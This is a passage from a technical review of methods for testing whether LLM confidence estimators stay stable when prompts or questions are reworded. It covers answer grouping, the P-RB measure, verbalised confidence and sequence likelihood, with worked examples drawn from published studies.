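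The confidence prompt matters only for estimators that require asking the model a second question. Xia and colleagues wrote seven versions for verbalised confidence. Some change the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100 per cent, 0 to 10), some change the key word ("probability", "confidence", "certainty"), and two offer 13 phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", as a plain list or as lettered options. The answer stays the same, so answers don't need to be grouped. Verbalised confidence is noticeably less robust to rewording the confidence prompt than to rewording the answering prompt, so a report should state which prompt varied.

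Converting the replies to one scale can itself create differences. The 13 phrases map to values from 0.02 to 0.95, so a model that would give 1.00 as a number can reach at most 0.95 in words. The printed "certainty" prompt uses a scale from 0 to 10, although Xia and colleagues describe it as a change of key word on the scale from 0 to 1. A reply of "1" could therefore mean complete certainty or 10 per cent. It is safer to change one feature at a time and store the raw reply next to the converted number.

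Rewording the question comes closest to how users differ, but it carries the greatest risk of changing the meaning. Xia and colleagues left the questions alone to avoid introducing ambiguity. In one of their examples, the question "What genre is Amen?" has the reference answer "situation comedy", but a Mistral model's answers included drama and reggae. A rewording that mentioned television would settle which Amen is meant. Both the answer and the confidence should then change, and a robustness test would wrongly count that change against the estimator.

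### Screening reworded questions

In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) drew 200 multiple-choice questions from two medical datasets and had GPT-4o-mini reword each one in ten different ways, such as expanding abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with everyday ones or reordering the sentence. They instructed it not to change numbers, negations, timing, side of the body, severity or medication. They kept the answer options fixed, so the tested models only had to pick a letter and there were no free-text answers to group.

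A common way to screen rewordings is to compare sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. Alkaeed and colleagues rejected this method because "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can receive a high similarity score. They used three entailment classifiers instead. A rewording passed a classifier if the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.85 that the original implied the rewording, at least 0.85 that the rewording implied the original, and a low probability of contradiction in both directions. Each rewording had to pass at least two of the three.

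| Step | Versions left or rejected |
|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o-mini | 2,000 |
| Approved by two of three entailment classifiers | 1,776 |
| Of these, rejected by the language-model judges | 23 |
| Of these, rejected by a clinician working blind | 15 |
| Restored when the clinician re-examined the judges' 23 | 8 |
| Final set | 1,761 |

The judges were GPT-5.2 and MedLLaMA3, a medical model. The counts imply that all 15 versions the clinician rejected were among the 23 the judges rejected. The final set would therefore have been the same if the clinician had read only those 23 versions instead of all 1,776. This is encouraging for testers who can get little of an expert's time, but the evidence comes from one clinician and two datasets.

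The procedure has two weak points. Alkaeed and colleagues chose the 0.85 threshold by its agreement with the language-model judges, so the classifiers and the judges are not fully independent checks. The clinician also never reviewed the 224 versions that the classifiers discarded. Some of these may have been faithful but freer rewordings, and leaving them out would make the test too easy.

### Generating the answers

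For the prompt test, Xia and colleagues use greedy decoding and take one answer per prompt. If they sampled, an answer could change by chance, and the tester would attribute the change to the prompt. Greedy decoding mostly removes this problem, but numerical noise remains. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran identical prompts five times at near-zero temperature, and 89.8 per cent of the outputs matched. Running the same prompt several times shows how much the answers vary without any rewording.

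A tester also has to choose whether to let the model write a new answer under each prompt or to score one fixed answer under all of them. The formal definition of robustness holds the answer y fixed and changes only the prompt t. In practice, Xia and colleagues let the model write new answers and keep those that match in meaning. New answers are closer to what users see, but their wording can vary. If the model answers "Concave" under one prompt and "Concave lens" under another, part of the change in confidence comes from the extra word. With an open model, the tester can instead place the same answer text after every prompt and recompute its token probabilities and hidden states. This isolates the effect of the prompt, but it may score an answer that the model would not have given under that prompt.

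For the answer test, Xia and colleagues group ten sampled answers per question. Ten is also the usual number in research on semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. Ten samples are enough to find the common meanings but not the rare ones. An answer with a probability of 0.10 is absent from ten samples 35 per cent of the time. A lower temperature makes rare answers rarer. Lowering it from 1 to 0.7 can cut a probability of 0.10 to about 0.05, and that answer is then absent from ten samples almost 60 per cent of the time.

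McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, calculate when to expect such gaps. If the frequencies of the meanings follow Zipf's law, so that the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on, ten samples will probably miss at least one meaning as soon as there are more than four. They also borrow an estimate from ecology, where researchers infer the number of unseen species from the number they saw only once. With n samples, k observed meanings and f meanings that occur exactly once, the estimated total is

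$$\widehat{S} = \frac{k\,n}{n-f}$$

Suppose that six of ten samples share one meaning, two share another, and the remaining two each have a meaning of their own. Then k = 4 and f = 2, so the estimate is 40/8 = 5 meanings, one more than the tester saw. If all ten answers differ in meaning, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no estimate, so the tester knows only that ten samples were too few.

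A higher temperature brings more meanings into the sample, and McCabe and colleagues use 1.0. But a deployed system would almost never give some of the additional answers. If the estimator is meant for a particular system, that system's own temperature is the natural choice.

### Deciding which answers mean the same

None of the three measures needs correctness labels, which Xia and colleagues see as an advantage for ambiguous questions and for questions whose answers change over time. The measures instead use judgments of equivalence, which a tester can get from an entailment classifier or a language model.

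If the tester uses two-way entailment, the criterion of Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, they should give the classifier the question along with each answer, because a name alone doesn't make a claim. The tester then needs a rule for forming groups from the pairwise results. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a common rule, which compares each new answer with one representative of every existing group and opens a new group if none matches. *VISTA* (2026), which uses a small language model to check entailment, tests all pairs and puts two answers in the same group whenever a chain of matches connects them. For ten answers, testing all 45 pairs in both directions takes 90 queries. The first rule takes 18 queries if all ten answers agree and 90 if they all differ.

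Both rules assume that matching is transitive, so that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), which also compares answers with representatives, states this assumption explicitly. Real judges can violate it. For example, if the answers to a question about someone's birthplace are "Paris, France", "France" and "Lyon, France", no two of them match under strict two-way entailment. But a judge that follows the instruction in *VISTA*'s prompt to ignore differences in detail may match "France" with both of the others. The chain rule then puts Paris and Lyon in one group. Under the rule with representatives, the result depends on the order of the answers. All three share a group if "France" comes first, but Paris and Lyon stay apart if it comes last.

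Xia and colleagues give GPT-4o the question with all ten answers, and it returns the groups in a single call instead of comparing the answers in pairs. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) does the same but asks for a list with one group number per answer, which makes it easy to check that the judge hasn't dropped an answer or placed it twice. For 11 models and 4,000 test questions, this method takes 44,000 calls, whereas pairwise entailment could take almost four million. However, a small entailment classifier takes little compute to run and its weights do not change, while the provider of a hosted model can replace it between runs of the test.

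The following invented example shows how much the criterion matters. The question is "In which city was Immanuel Kant born?" and the reference answer is "Königsberg". The letters mark the groups that result from applying each criterion literally. No model produced them.

| Sampled answer | Relation to the reference | Literal two-way entailment | Xia and colleagues' instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
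| Königsberg (four times) | identical | A | A |
| I'm fairly sure it was Königsberg | hedged | B | A |
| Königsberg, Prussia | more specific | C | A |
| Kaliningrad | today's name | D | A |
| Królewiec | Polish name | E | A |
| Prussia | less specific | F | B |
| Berlin | another city | G | C |

The ten answers form seven groups under one criterion, the largest with four members, and three groups under the other, the largest with eight. Recognizing that "Königsberg" implies "Kaliningrad" requires knowing that the city changed its name, and a small classifier trained on English sentences may lack that knowledge. The instructions to GPT-4o cover the alias and the translation, since they count different names for the same entity as equivalent. They do not mention less specific answers, so a judge might also group "Prussia" with the others. Extra detail can also change the meaning, since "Königsberg,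 Bavaria" is a different town.

Xia and colleagues' data contain similar cases. They count "Concave" and "Concave lens" as one answer. A Qwen model gave the name of the Chinese city Luoyang in Chinese characters, which exact string matching would treat as a different answer from the English spelling. Asked about a chess tournament, a Mistral model produced "Riyadh, Saudi Arabia", "Tbilisi, Georgia" and "Carlsen vs. Caruana 2018", which is not a place. A tester should write down rules for aliases, levels of detail, refusals and replies of the wrong type before looking at any confidence estimates.

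Grouping errors distort the measures in predictable directions. If the judge merges "Paris" and "Lyon", an estimator that correctly gives them different confidences looks unstable. In the prompt test, the same error keeps a prompt that changed the answer, so an estimator that correctly changes its confidence looks fragile. If the judge separates "Everest" from "Mount Everest", an estimator that correctly gives both the same confidence looks insensitive.

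### How reliable the groups are

Xia and colleagues checked GPT-4o on 200 judgments, 50 from each dataset. The other judges were two people, one with a background in AI and one without, and GPT-5.5. For correctness, each judge labelled the answers:

| Pair of judges | Agreement | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 0.930 | 0.839 |
| GPT-4o and annotator 1 | 0.930 | 0.842 |
| GPT-4o and annotator 2 | 0.900 | 0.774 |
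| GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 | 0.920 | 0.812 |

Cohen's κ corrects for chance agreement. It equals (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each judge assigned labels at random at their usual rates. For the two annotators, the figures imply a p_e of about 0.57. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, which is the most this kind of check can show.

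The check on the groups was easier to pass because the annotators and GPT-5.5 only approved or rejected GPT-4o's partition instead of grouping the answers themselves. The two annotators approved 97.5 and 96.5 per cent of the partitions, GPT-5.5 approved 90.5 per cent, and the three unanimously approved 88.4 per cent. People tend to accept a reasonable proposal that they would not have made themselves, so independent groupings would probably have agreed less often. Any questions in the sample whose ten answers were identical would also have raised the approval rate. The sample is also small, so the 95 per cent interval for GPT-5.5's approval rate runs from roughly 86 to 95 per cent.

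Other audits give error rates of similar size. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites about 94 per cent accuracy for language-model grouping on short factual questions, with most errors on long-winded refusals that the model put in separate groups. A small entailment model did somewhat worse in *Anchor and Check* (2026), where 8 per cent of 200 merged pairs were clearly wrong. On two question-answering tasks, replacing exact string matching with this model lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 points. Grouping answers by meaning therefore does not improve on exact matching if the classifier is weak.

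Xia and colleagues also test GPT-4o itself, so in those runs it judges its own answers. They argue that this cannot affect the new measures, which use no correctness labels. But the measures use GPT-4o's grouping of answers by meaning, which the argument does not cover.

All the judges in the check followed the same written instructions, so the check cannot show whether the groups depend on the wording of the judge's prompt. Subasic and colleagues studied this problem for language-model judges in general. They took existing prompts for judging material such as dialogue, answers and summaries, and had Claude 3 Opus write four rewordings of each. Human raters gave the pairs of prompts a score of 76 out of 100 for whether they asked for the same task. Five models then judged the same material using every version of each prompt.

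With an unchanged prompt, agreement between runs was 0.89 on Fleiss' κ, a relative of Cohen's κ for more than two sets of judgments. With reworded prompts, it fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, though the table gives an average of 0.40 across models and tasks. Human annotators who received the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. Similarity between two prompts, measured with sentence embeddings, did not predict how well the resulting judgments agreed.

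Agreement was highest, at 0.69, for judging whether an answer follows from given evidence. It was 0.47 for correctness against a reference and 0.28 for open-ended quality. The task most similar to grouping answers was rating how much content two texts share, where agreement averaged 0.39 and GPT-4o reached 0.54. That task uses a scale of 1 to 5, which allows more disagreement than a choice between "same" and "different", and short factual answers should be easier to compare than most of the material in the study. However, yes-or-no judgments can also have low agreement, which was only 0.26 to 0.39 for dialogue quality.

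Subasic and colleagues propose running the judge under all five prompts and keeping a verdict only if more than half of the runs agree. On two of three datasets, this raised the correlation with human scores to slightly above 0.6, from about 0.55 for a plain average of the five. On the third it made almost no difference. Some of the gain may come from discarding the hardest cases, and Subasic and colleagues did not compare the method with repeated runs of a single prompt.

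A first check for a confidence test needs only a few hundred questions. The tester groups the answers under several versions of the judge's prompt and recomputes the three measures each time. If the ranking of the estimators changes, the grouping is too unreliable to support a comparison. The judge should run at a temperature near zero, because at 0.7 Subasic and colleagues found a κ of only 0.39 even with an unchanged prompt.

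### What the filters remove

In the prompt test, Xia and colleagues keep a prompt for a given question only if its answer means the same as the answer under the default prompt. Their published fractions include the default prompt itself, whose answer matches by definition. Leaving it out gives the share of actual rewordings that preserved the answer:

| Dataset | Prompts kept, out of ten | Rewordings that preserved the answer |
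|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 8.8 | 86% |
| SciQ | 8.6 | 84% |
| Natural Questions | 7.0 | 66% |
| PopQA | 6.4 | 60% |

The models are less accurate on the other two datasets than on TriviaQA and SciQ, so the filter removes more prompts there. It therefore tends to remove the cases in which a new wording has the largest effect. If a question's answer changes under all nine other prompts, only the default prompt remains, and a single confidence value has no spread. The tester has to exclude such questions explicitly, or a formula based on the standard deviation will score them as perfectly robust.

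The default prompt also affects the result. If it produces "K2" while the nine others produce "Everest", the filter keeps one prompt out of ten. Starting from the most common meaning would keep nine, but the test would then apply to the model's usual answer rather than the one that users of the default prompt receive.

In the answer test, measuring stability requires at least two answers in the largest meaning group, which excludes only questions whose ten answers all differ in meaning. Measuring sensitivity requires at least two groups, which excludes far more questions. If a model gives its main answer 95 per cent of the time, all ten samples agree in 60 per cent of runs, so the question enters the sensitivity test in only 40 per cent of them. At 99 per cent, it enters in about 10 per cent. The excluded questions include those that the model gets wrong in the same way every time, where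 users especially need the model's confidence to be low.

The questions selected for the sensitivity test differ between models. A model with more consistent answers contributes fewer questions, and those are the ones it is least certain about. A difference in sensitivity between two models can therefore come from the questions rather than the estimator. Testers can reduce this problem by comparing the models only on questions that qualify for both, and they can publish the number of qualifying questions so that readers can judge how large the problem is. Comparing several estimators on one model avoids the problem, because they all score the same answers in the same groups.

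Grouping errors also matter more after selection. Suppose the answers to 300 of 1,000 questions truly have two or more meanings, and the judge wrongly splits the answers to 5 per cent of the other 700. The sensitivity test then covers 335 questions, and the answers to about one in ten of them have only a single meaning. On those 35 questions, an estimator that treats equivalent answers alike scores zero, and one that reacts to an added article or a change of spelling is wrongly credited with sensitivity.

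## Measuring robustness to reworded prompts

If a reworded prompt leaves the meaning of an answer unchanged, the answer is as likely to be correct as before, so its confidence should not move. Xia and colleagues first state this as a condition that an estimator either meets or fails. An estimator f is robust with tolerance ε if, for every pair of prompts t and t′ with the same meaning,

$$|f(y,x,t)-f(y,x,t')|\le\varepsilon$$

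With ε = 0.1, confidences of 0.80, 0.84 and 0.88 for one question pass, and 0.80, 0.84 and 0.91 fail. A single failing question is enough for the estimator to fail, so the condition is too strict for comparing real methods. The measure P-RB uses an average instead. Let I_i be the set of prompts that keep the answer to question i, and let c_ij be the confidence under prompt j. Then

$$\text{P-RB} = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Std}\big(\{c_{ij}: j\in I_i\}\big)$$

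The standard deviation is the square root of the mean squared distance from the question's average confidence. In one example, Xia and colleagues asked a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters which element, named for members of Greek mythology, has the symbol Ti. Its answers under all ten prompts had the same meaning, and the sequence likelihoods, sorted from low to high, were 0.79, 0.84, 0.87, 0.90, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. Their mean is 0.911 and the mean squared distance from it is 0.0042, so the standard deviation is 0.065. The P-RB for this question is therefore 1 − 0.065 = 0.935, which matches the published 0.93 up to rounding.

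Other estimators did much worse on the same ten answers:

| Estimator | P-RB | Lowest confidence | Highest confidence | Prompts with confidence below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calib1 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Platt scaling | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.93 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0 |
| P(IK) | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 2 |
| P(True) | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 8 |
| SAPLMA | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 7 |
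| Verbalised confidence | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 5 |

Calib1 uses only the text of the question and answer. Its estimate stayed at 0.61, which suggests that the wording of the answer hardly changed and that the other estimates changed because of the instruction. Those changes also appear to be related, since the five prompts under which the model stated a confidence of 1.00 are also the five with the highest P(True), although P(True) was only 0.08 for three of them.

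### Reading a P-RB score

The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 0.5, when half of them are 0 and half are 1. P-RB therefore ranges from 0.5 to 1, but in practice scores don't fall in most of the lower half of that range. A baseline in the original version of Xia and colleagues' paper drew every confidence at random between 0 and 1 and scored 0.728. A P-RB of 0.86 is only about halfway between that random baseline and perfect robustness.

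Some statistical software divides by n − 1 instead of n when it computes a standard deviation. With n − 1, five confidences of 0 and five of 1 have a standard deviation of 0.527, which puts the P-RB below 0.5. The published 0.50 for verbalised confidence in the table implies that Xia and colleagues divide by n.

Dividing by n when calculating the standard deviation makes the score depend on how many prompts survive the filter. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average standard deviation of 1/6, so the random baseline would score 0.83 with two prompts per question, compared with 0.73 with ten. An estimator can therefore look more robust on questions where rewording often changes the answer, because fewer prompts survive. A tester can avoid this by using the mean absolute difference in confidence between all pairs of prompts, which averages 1/3 for random numbers however many prompts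 remain.

Confidence estimates with the same P-RB can behave very differently. A score of 0.95 means an average standard deviation of 0.05. Every question might have a confidence of 0.65 under half of the prompts and 0.75 under the other half. Or the confidence might stay the same for nine questions in ten, while for the tenth it is 0 under half of the prompts and 1 under the rest. With a decision threshold of 0.5, rewording never changes a decision in the first case, but it changes the decision on one question in ten in the second.

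The tolerance ε does not resolve this ambiguity. If all confidences for a question lie within ε of each other, their standard deviation is at most ε/2, so an estimator that meets the condition everywhere has

$$\text{P-RB}\ge 1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

Reaching this bound is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. For ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.95, and both estimators in the example reach it, even though one estimator's confidence changes by 1 on some questions. A score below the bound is more informative because it means that at least one question violates the tolerance.

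P-RB also limits the average range, where a question's range is the gap between its highest and lowest confidence. If s is the average standard deviation, the average range is at least 2s, and with ten prompts it is at most √20 × s, or about 4.5s. A P-RB of 0.95 therefore corresponds to an average range between 0.10 and 0.22.

These limits are too loose for most decisions, and a tester who has the confidences can compute the exact values without collecting more data. It is good practice to publish P-RB with the distribution of the range over questions, for example its median and 95th percentile, and the share of questions whose confidence falls on both sides of the threshold that the system will use. In the Mistral case, P(IK) crosses a threshold of 0.5 despite a respectable P-RB of 0.89. Sequence likelihood does not cross 0.5 but would cross 0.85, so the threshold has to come from the application.

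The mean confidence under each prompt is a useful third figure because it can distinguish cases with the same P-RB. Suppose one of two prompts lowers every confidence by 0.1. The P-RB is 0.95 and the prompt means differ by 0.1, but the ranking of the questions is unchanged, and lowering the threshold by 0.1 for that prompt restores the original decisions. If the prompt instead raises half of the confidences by 0.1 and lowers the rest by 0.1, the P-RB is still 0.95, but the prompt means are equal and changing the threshold doesn't help.

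A model's confidences under two prompts can be highly correlated even when one prompt produces much lower confidences than the other. If rewording the prompt lowers every confidence by 0.3, the correlation with the original confidences is still 1.

### The effect of scale

P-RB is higher for estimators whose confidences lie close together. Random numbers drawn between 0.45 and 0.55 instead of between 0 and 1 would score 0.97. Platt scaling raises P-RB in the same way. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it scores 0.99, while the sequence likelihood from which it is computed scores 0.95, so the measured variation is four fifths lower. However, Platt scaling keeps the order of the scores, so every threshold on the scaled score corresponds to a threshold on the raw one. With matching thresholds, rewording changes exactly the same decisions for both.

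One remedy is to take the standard deviation of confidence across rewordings of each question, average it over questions, and divide it by the standard deviation of the questions' mean confidences. Squeezing all confidences together shrinks both quantities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. A ratio of 0.2 means that rewording a question changes confidence much less than switching to a different question does. If the confidences were random numbers, the ratio with ten prompts per question would be about 3. Platt scaling can still change the ratio somewhat, because its curve is steeper in some places than in others. The share of questions whose confidence crosses a threshold is therefore still the more direct comparison.

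### Results for ten estimators

The current version of Xia and colleagues' paper tests all ten estimators on ten open models, using the ten mild rewordings of the answering prompt. Only five of the estimators work on GPT-4o, because its provider does not expose internal states or full token distributions.

| Estimator | P-RB, Natural Questions | P-RB, TriviaQA | P-RB, GPT-4o on four datasets | AUROC, Natural Questions |
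|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted probability | 0.99 | 0.99 | – | 0.71 |
| Platt scaling | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Attention score | 0.99 | 0.99 | – | 0.58 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Hidden score | 0.98 | 0.99 | – | 0.61 |
| Calib1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| P(IK) | 0.96 | 0.96 | – | 0.64 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| P(True) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
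| SAPLMA | 0.87 | 0.86 | – | 0.75 |

Over all four datasets, SAPLMA ranges from 0.86 to 0.92 and P(True) from 0.93 to 0.95. Most other results lie between 0.94 and 0.99.

On Natural Questions, SAPLMA ranks correct answers above wrong ones better than any other estimator, but it is by far the least robust. Its average range there is at least 0.26, so a harmless change to the instruction typically moves the confidence by a quarter of the scale or more. The attention score is almost perfectly robust, but its AUROC is not far above chance. Across models and estimators, Xia and colleagues find a Kendall correlation of −0.33 between P-RB and AUROC, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The correlation between P-RB and the Brier score is 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. A tester therefore cannot infer robustness from a good Brier score and has, if anything, more reason to check it when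 the AUROC is good.

The two trained probes behave differently, although both read the model's final layer. In the Mistral case, SAPLMA's output was above 0.9 under three prompts and below 0.4 under the other seven. This is consistent with a sharp boundary between "correct" and "wrong" that the instruction can push an answer across. The cause of the difference between the probes is unclear because they differ in both the position they read (the end of the answer or of the question) and the type of classifier (several layers or one). Fitting a linear layer to the state that SAPLMA uses could separate these two factors. Training on answers from several prompts might also help, but Xia and colleagues do not report testing this.

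Estimators that don't use the answer can also lack robustness. P(IK) is one, and its confidence in the Mistral case varied between 0.42 and 0.76.

P(True) can fail completely on a single question even when its average robustness is good. Xia and colleagues asked a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters to name the electrode at which oxidation occurs. It correctly answered "anode" under all ten prompts, but P(True) was 1.00 under five of them and 0.00 under the other five, the worst possible result for robustness. Verbalised confidence was 0.95 throughout. In the Mistral case, it was verbalised confidence that alternated between 0 and 1. Neither these two cases nor an average P-RB can show how common such reversals are. P(True) had an average standard deviation of 0.07 on Natural Questions, so up to 14 per cent of those questions could behave like the anode question if confidence on all the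 others stayed constant.

### Why the paper's two versions disagree on verbalised confidence

The original version of Xia and colleagues' paper called verbalised confidence the least robust of five methods. In the current version, it is among the most robust of ten. Most of the difference comes from which prompt they reworded. In the original comparison, they reworded the confidence prompt for verbalised confidence and the answering prompt for the four other methods, reasoning that each method should face changes to the prompt that affects it most directly. The current comparison rewords the answering prompt for all methods. Both versions report the alternative test in an appendix:

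| P-RB of verbalised confidence | Rewording the answering prompt | Rewording the confidence prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original version, nine models | 0.968 | 0.904 |
| Current version | 0.986 | 0.913 |

The two versions agree within each column to about 0.02. In the original version, verbalised confidence ranked last at 0.904, behind sequence likelihood at 0.916 and P(True) at 0.939. At 0.968, it would have ranked third, behind Calib1 and Platt scaling. The current paper's discussion of cases still reflects the earlier comparison. It describes verbalised confidence as noticeably less robust and calls this consistent with the main results, although the main tables show the reverse.

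Xia and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the gap between the columns. If a reworded answering prompt produces the same answer, the model receives an almost identical request to rate it, whereas a reworded confidence prompt changes that request. In one case with GPT-4o, the stated confidence varied between 0.05 and 0.95 when only the confidence prompt changed.

Some of the variation comes from converting the replies to numbers. A model that states complete certainty on the five numerical prompts and picks "Almost Certain" on the two that offer phrases gets 1.00 five times and 0.95 twice. Its P-RB is then 0.977, even though its confidence has not changed. The ambiguous scale of the "certainty" prompt can lower P-RB further. If the tester records a reply of "1" as 0.1 when it stood for complete certainty, the P-RB for that question falls to 0.69. A tester should therefore compute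 P-RB first over the prompts with an unambiguous numerical scale, and then add the others.

Robustness depends on the model more for verbalised confidence than for most methods. In the original version, its P-RB under reworded confidence prompts was 0.949 for the Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 0.945 for GPT-4o, but only 0.751 for the OLMo model with 7 billion, which is close to the random baseline. Replies to prompts that differ only in scale or key word correlated better with each other than with replies to prompts that offer phrases. Models with up to 32 billion parameters did worst when the phrases were presented as lettered options.

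Which column matters for a deployed system depends on who writes the prompts. If developers keep the confidence prompt fixed but users change the instructions, the test of the answering prompt applies. If a team copies a confidence threshold from a system with a different confidence prompt, the lower figures apply.

### One answer scored after different prompts

The rewordings in these tests are too similar to show how sequence likelihood behaves under larger changes. Kim and Kang (2026) tested this in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, using five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four datasets, for a total of 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 questions each. The model answered each question once and stated its confidence in the same reply. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the correctness label fixed, and computed the sequence likelihood of that answer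 after different preceding texts.

The bare context and the generating context are the two extremes among these texts. In the bare context, the prompt contains only the question followed by the word "Answer:", and the answer begins the model's reply. In the generating context, the prompt is the full one under which the model originally wrote the answer. This prompt, from Tian and colleagues, asks for a short guess and the probability that the guess is correct.

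The mean sequence likelihood, averaged over the settings, was 0.149 in the bare context and 0.732 in the generating context. Kim and Kang do not compute P-RB, but these means imply an upper limit. With two contexts, the standard deviation is half the difference between the confidences, so the average standard deviation is at least 0.29 and P-RB is at most 0.71. Assigning two random confidences to each question would give a P-RB of 0.83. At a threshold of 0.5, a system would accept at most 30 per cent of the answers in the bare context and at least 46 per cent of the same answers in the generating context.

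This change barely affected the average ECE, which was 0.309 in the bare context and 0.308 in the generating context. The sequence likelihoods were too low in 18 of 20 settings in the bare context and too high in all 20 in the generating context, but the errors happened to be almost equally large on average.

The ranking of the answers changed too. The AUROC of sequence likelihood rose from 0.568 to 0.757, and it rose in every setting. Rescaling the scores alone could not have raised the AUROC, so the wording of the prompt affected how well sequence likelihood separates correct from wrong answers.

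To find out which part of the prompt matters, Kim and Kang built it up in steps. They crossed four prompts with two markers, "Answer:" and "Guess:", placed directly before the answer in the model's reply:

| Prompt before the answer | Mean score, "Answer:" | Mean score, "Guess:" | AUROC, "Answer:" | AUROC, "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.185 | 0.229 | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.582 | 0.722 | 0.719 |
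| Confidence prompt without its request for a probability | 0.608 | 0.663 | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full confidence prompt | 0.612 | 0.732 | 0.709 | 0.757 |

Most of the change comes from the instruction to answer briefly. With the marker "Answer:", it triples the mean score and raises the AUROC by 0.17. The request for a probability has little effect on the ranking when the marker is "Guess:". The brevity instruction probably helps because chat models often answer a bare question in a full sentence. A reply that starts directly with "Everest" is then improbable even if the model assigns little probability to any other mountain, and the low score reflects style. Once the prompt asks for a short answer, more of the remaining uncertainty is about the content.

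This also explains why sequence likelihood looks robust in Xia and colleagues' test. All ten of their prompts ask for a short answer or for the answer alone, so the test doesn't include the change that has the largest effect in Kim and Kang's experiment. Sequence likelihood's P-RB of 0.95 applies only to instructions that ask for brevity, so it doesn't show how robust the method would be in a system where some users ask for a short answer and others just type a question.

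### Fixed answers and new answers

An answer scores higher in the context that generated it partly because of a selection effect, since the model chose the answer there. Kim and Kang checked this by also collecting the answers each model gave under the short-guess instruction. In the bare context, which produced neither set, the two sets' mean scores differed by only 0.008. In the context that produced the original answers, the originals scored 0.187 higher, and 0.318 higher on questions where the two answers differed in wording.

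Greedy decoding favours answers that are probable under the current prompt, so a test in which the model writes a new answer under each prompt tends to compare high scores with other high scores. If the test reuses one answer instead, it compares a high score with the lower scores that answer gets under prompts where the model might not have chosen it. The two versions of Xia and colleagues' paper are consistent with this. In the original version, which scored the same answer under all ten prompts except with GPT-4o, sequence likelihood had an average P-RB of 0.916. In the current version, which uses new answers, its P-RB is 0.94 to 0.95. The models also differ between the versions, so this is not a controlled comparison.

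Selection does not explain the whole effect. When Kim and Kang repeated the comparison with answers generated under the short-guess instruction, the AUROC was 0.573 in the bare context, 0.730 under the confidence prompt and 0.775 under the short-guess instruction itself. Sequence likelihood was again much more useful after an instruction to be brief, even when that instruction had not produced the answer.

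A test with fixed answers suits a system that checks answers from elsewhere, such as a second model or a database, while a test with new answers suits a system that scores what it has just written. Either way, the tester should publish the full prompt that precedes the answer, including the chat template, the text that separates the user's message from the model's reply. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 published methods and found enough detail to determine this prompt for 11 of them.

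### Consequences for comparisons and calibration

Changing the context can reverse which of two estimators performs better. In the bare context, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, 0.134 higher than sequence likelihood. In the generating context, sequence likelihood led by 0.055. In 8 of the 20 settings, the better estimator changed and the 95 per cent intervals supported a clear winner in both contexts. There were also 8 clear reversals under ECE, though not always in the same direction. On average, the difference in ECE between the two estimators was 0.304 in the bare context and changed by 0.287 between contexts.

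Other choices in the evaluation matter less, or only under some conditions. These are the average changes in the difference between the two estimators, measured by ECE in the bare context:

| Choice | Change in the ECE difference |
|---|---|
| Text before the answer | 0.287 |
| Exact string match instead of a looser rule for correctness | 0.181 |
| Probability of the first token instead of sequence likelihood | 0.054 |
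| Formula used to estimate calibration error | 0.005 to 0.027 |

The rule for correctness changes the difference by only 0.005 in the generating context. Exact matching lowers accuracy by about 0.11. In the bare context, sequence likelihood is mostly below accuracy and stated confidence is above it, so lower accuracy reduces the error of sequence likelihood and increases the error of stated confidence. In the generating context, both are above accuracy, so both errors grow together.

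The shift was at least as large in four models with 14 to 72 billion parameters as in smaller models. It was weaker in base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, and their AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings. Multiple-choice questions also reduced the shift. When the models saw lettered options and even the shorter prompt asked for a letter only, the ECE difference changed by no more than 0.057 for four of the five models. For Qwen3.5-9B, it still changed by 0.148 and 0.343 on the two datasets that have options.

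Recalibration helps only if the prompt stays the same. Kim and Kang fitted Platt scaling in each context and then applied it to scores of the same answers from the other context. The Brier score got worse in all 20 settings. On average, it rose by 0.128 when they moved the scaling from the generating to the bare context, and by 0.049 in the other direction. For comparison, scaling fitted in the same context as the scores gave a Brier score of 0.200 in the bare context and 0.170 in the generating context. With isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function instead of an S-shaped curve, the average increases were 0.124 and 0.149. Anyone who changes the instruction in a deployed system should refit the calibration and choose the threshold again, even if the answers stay the same.

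### Rewording the question itself

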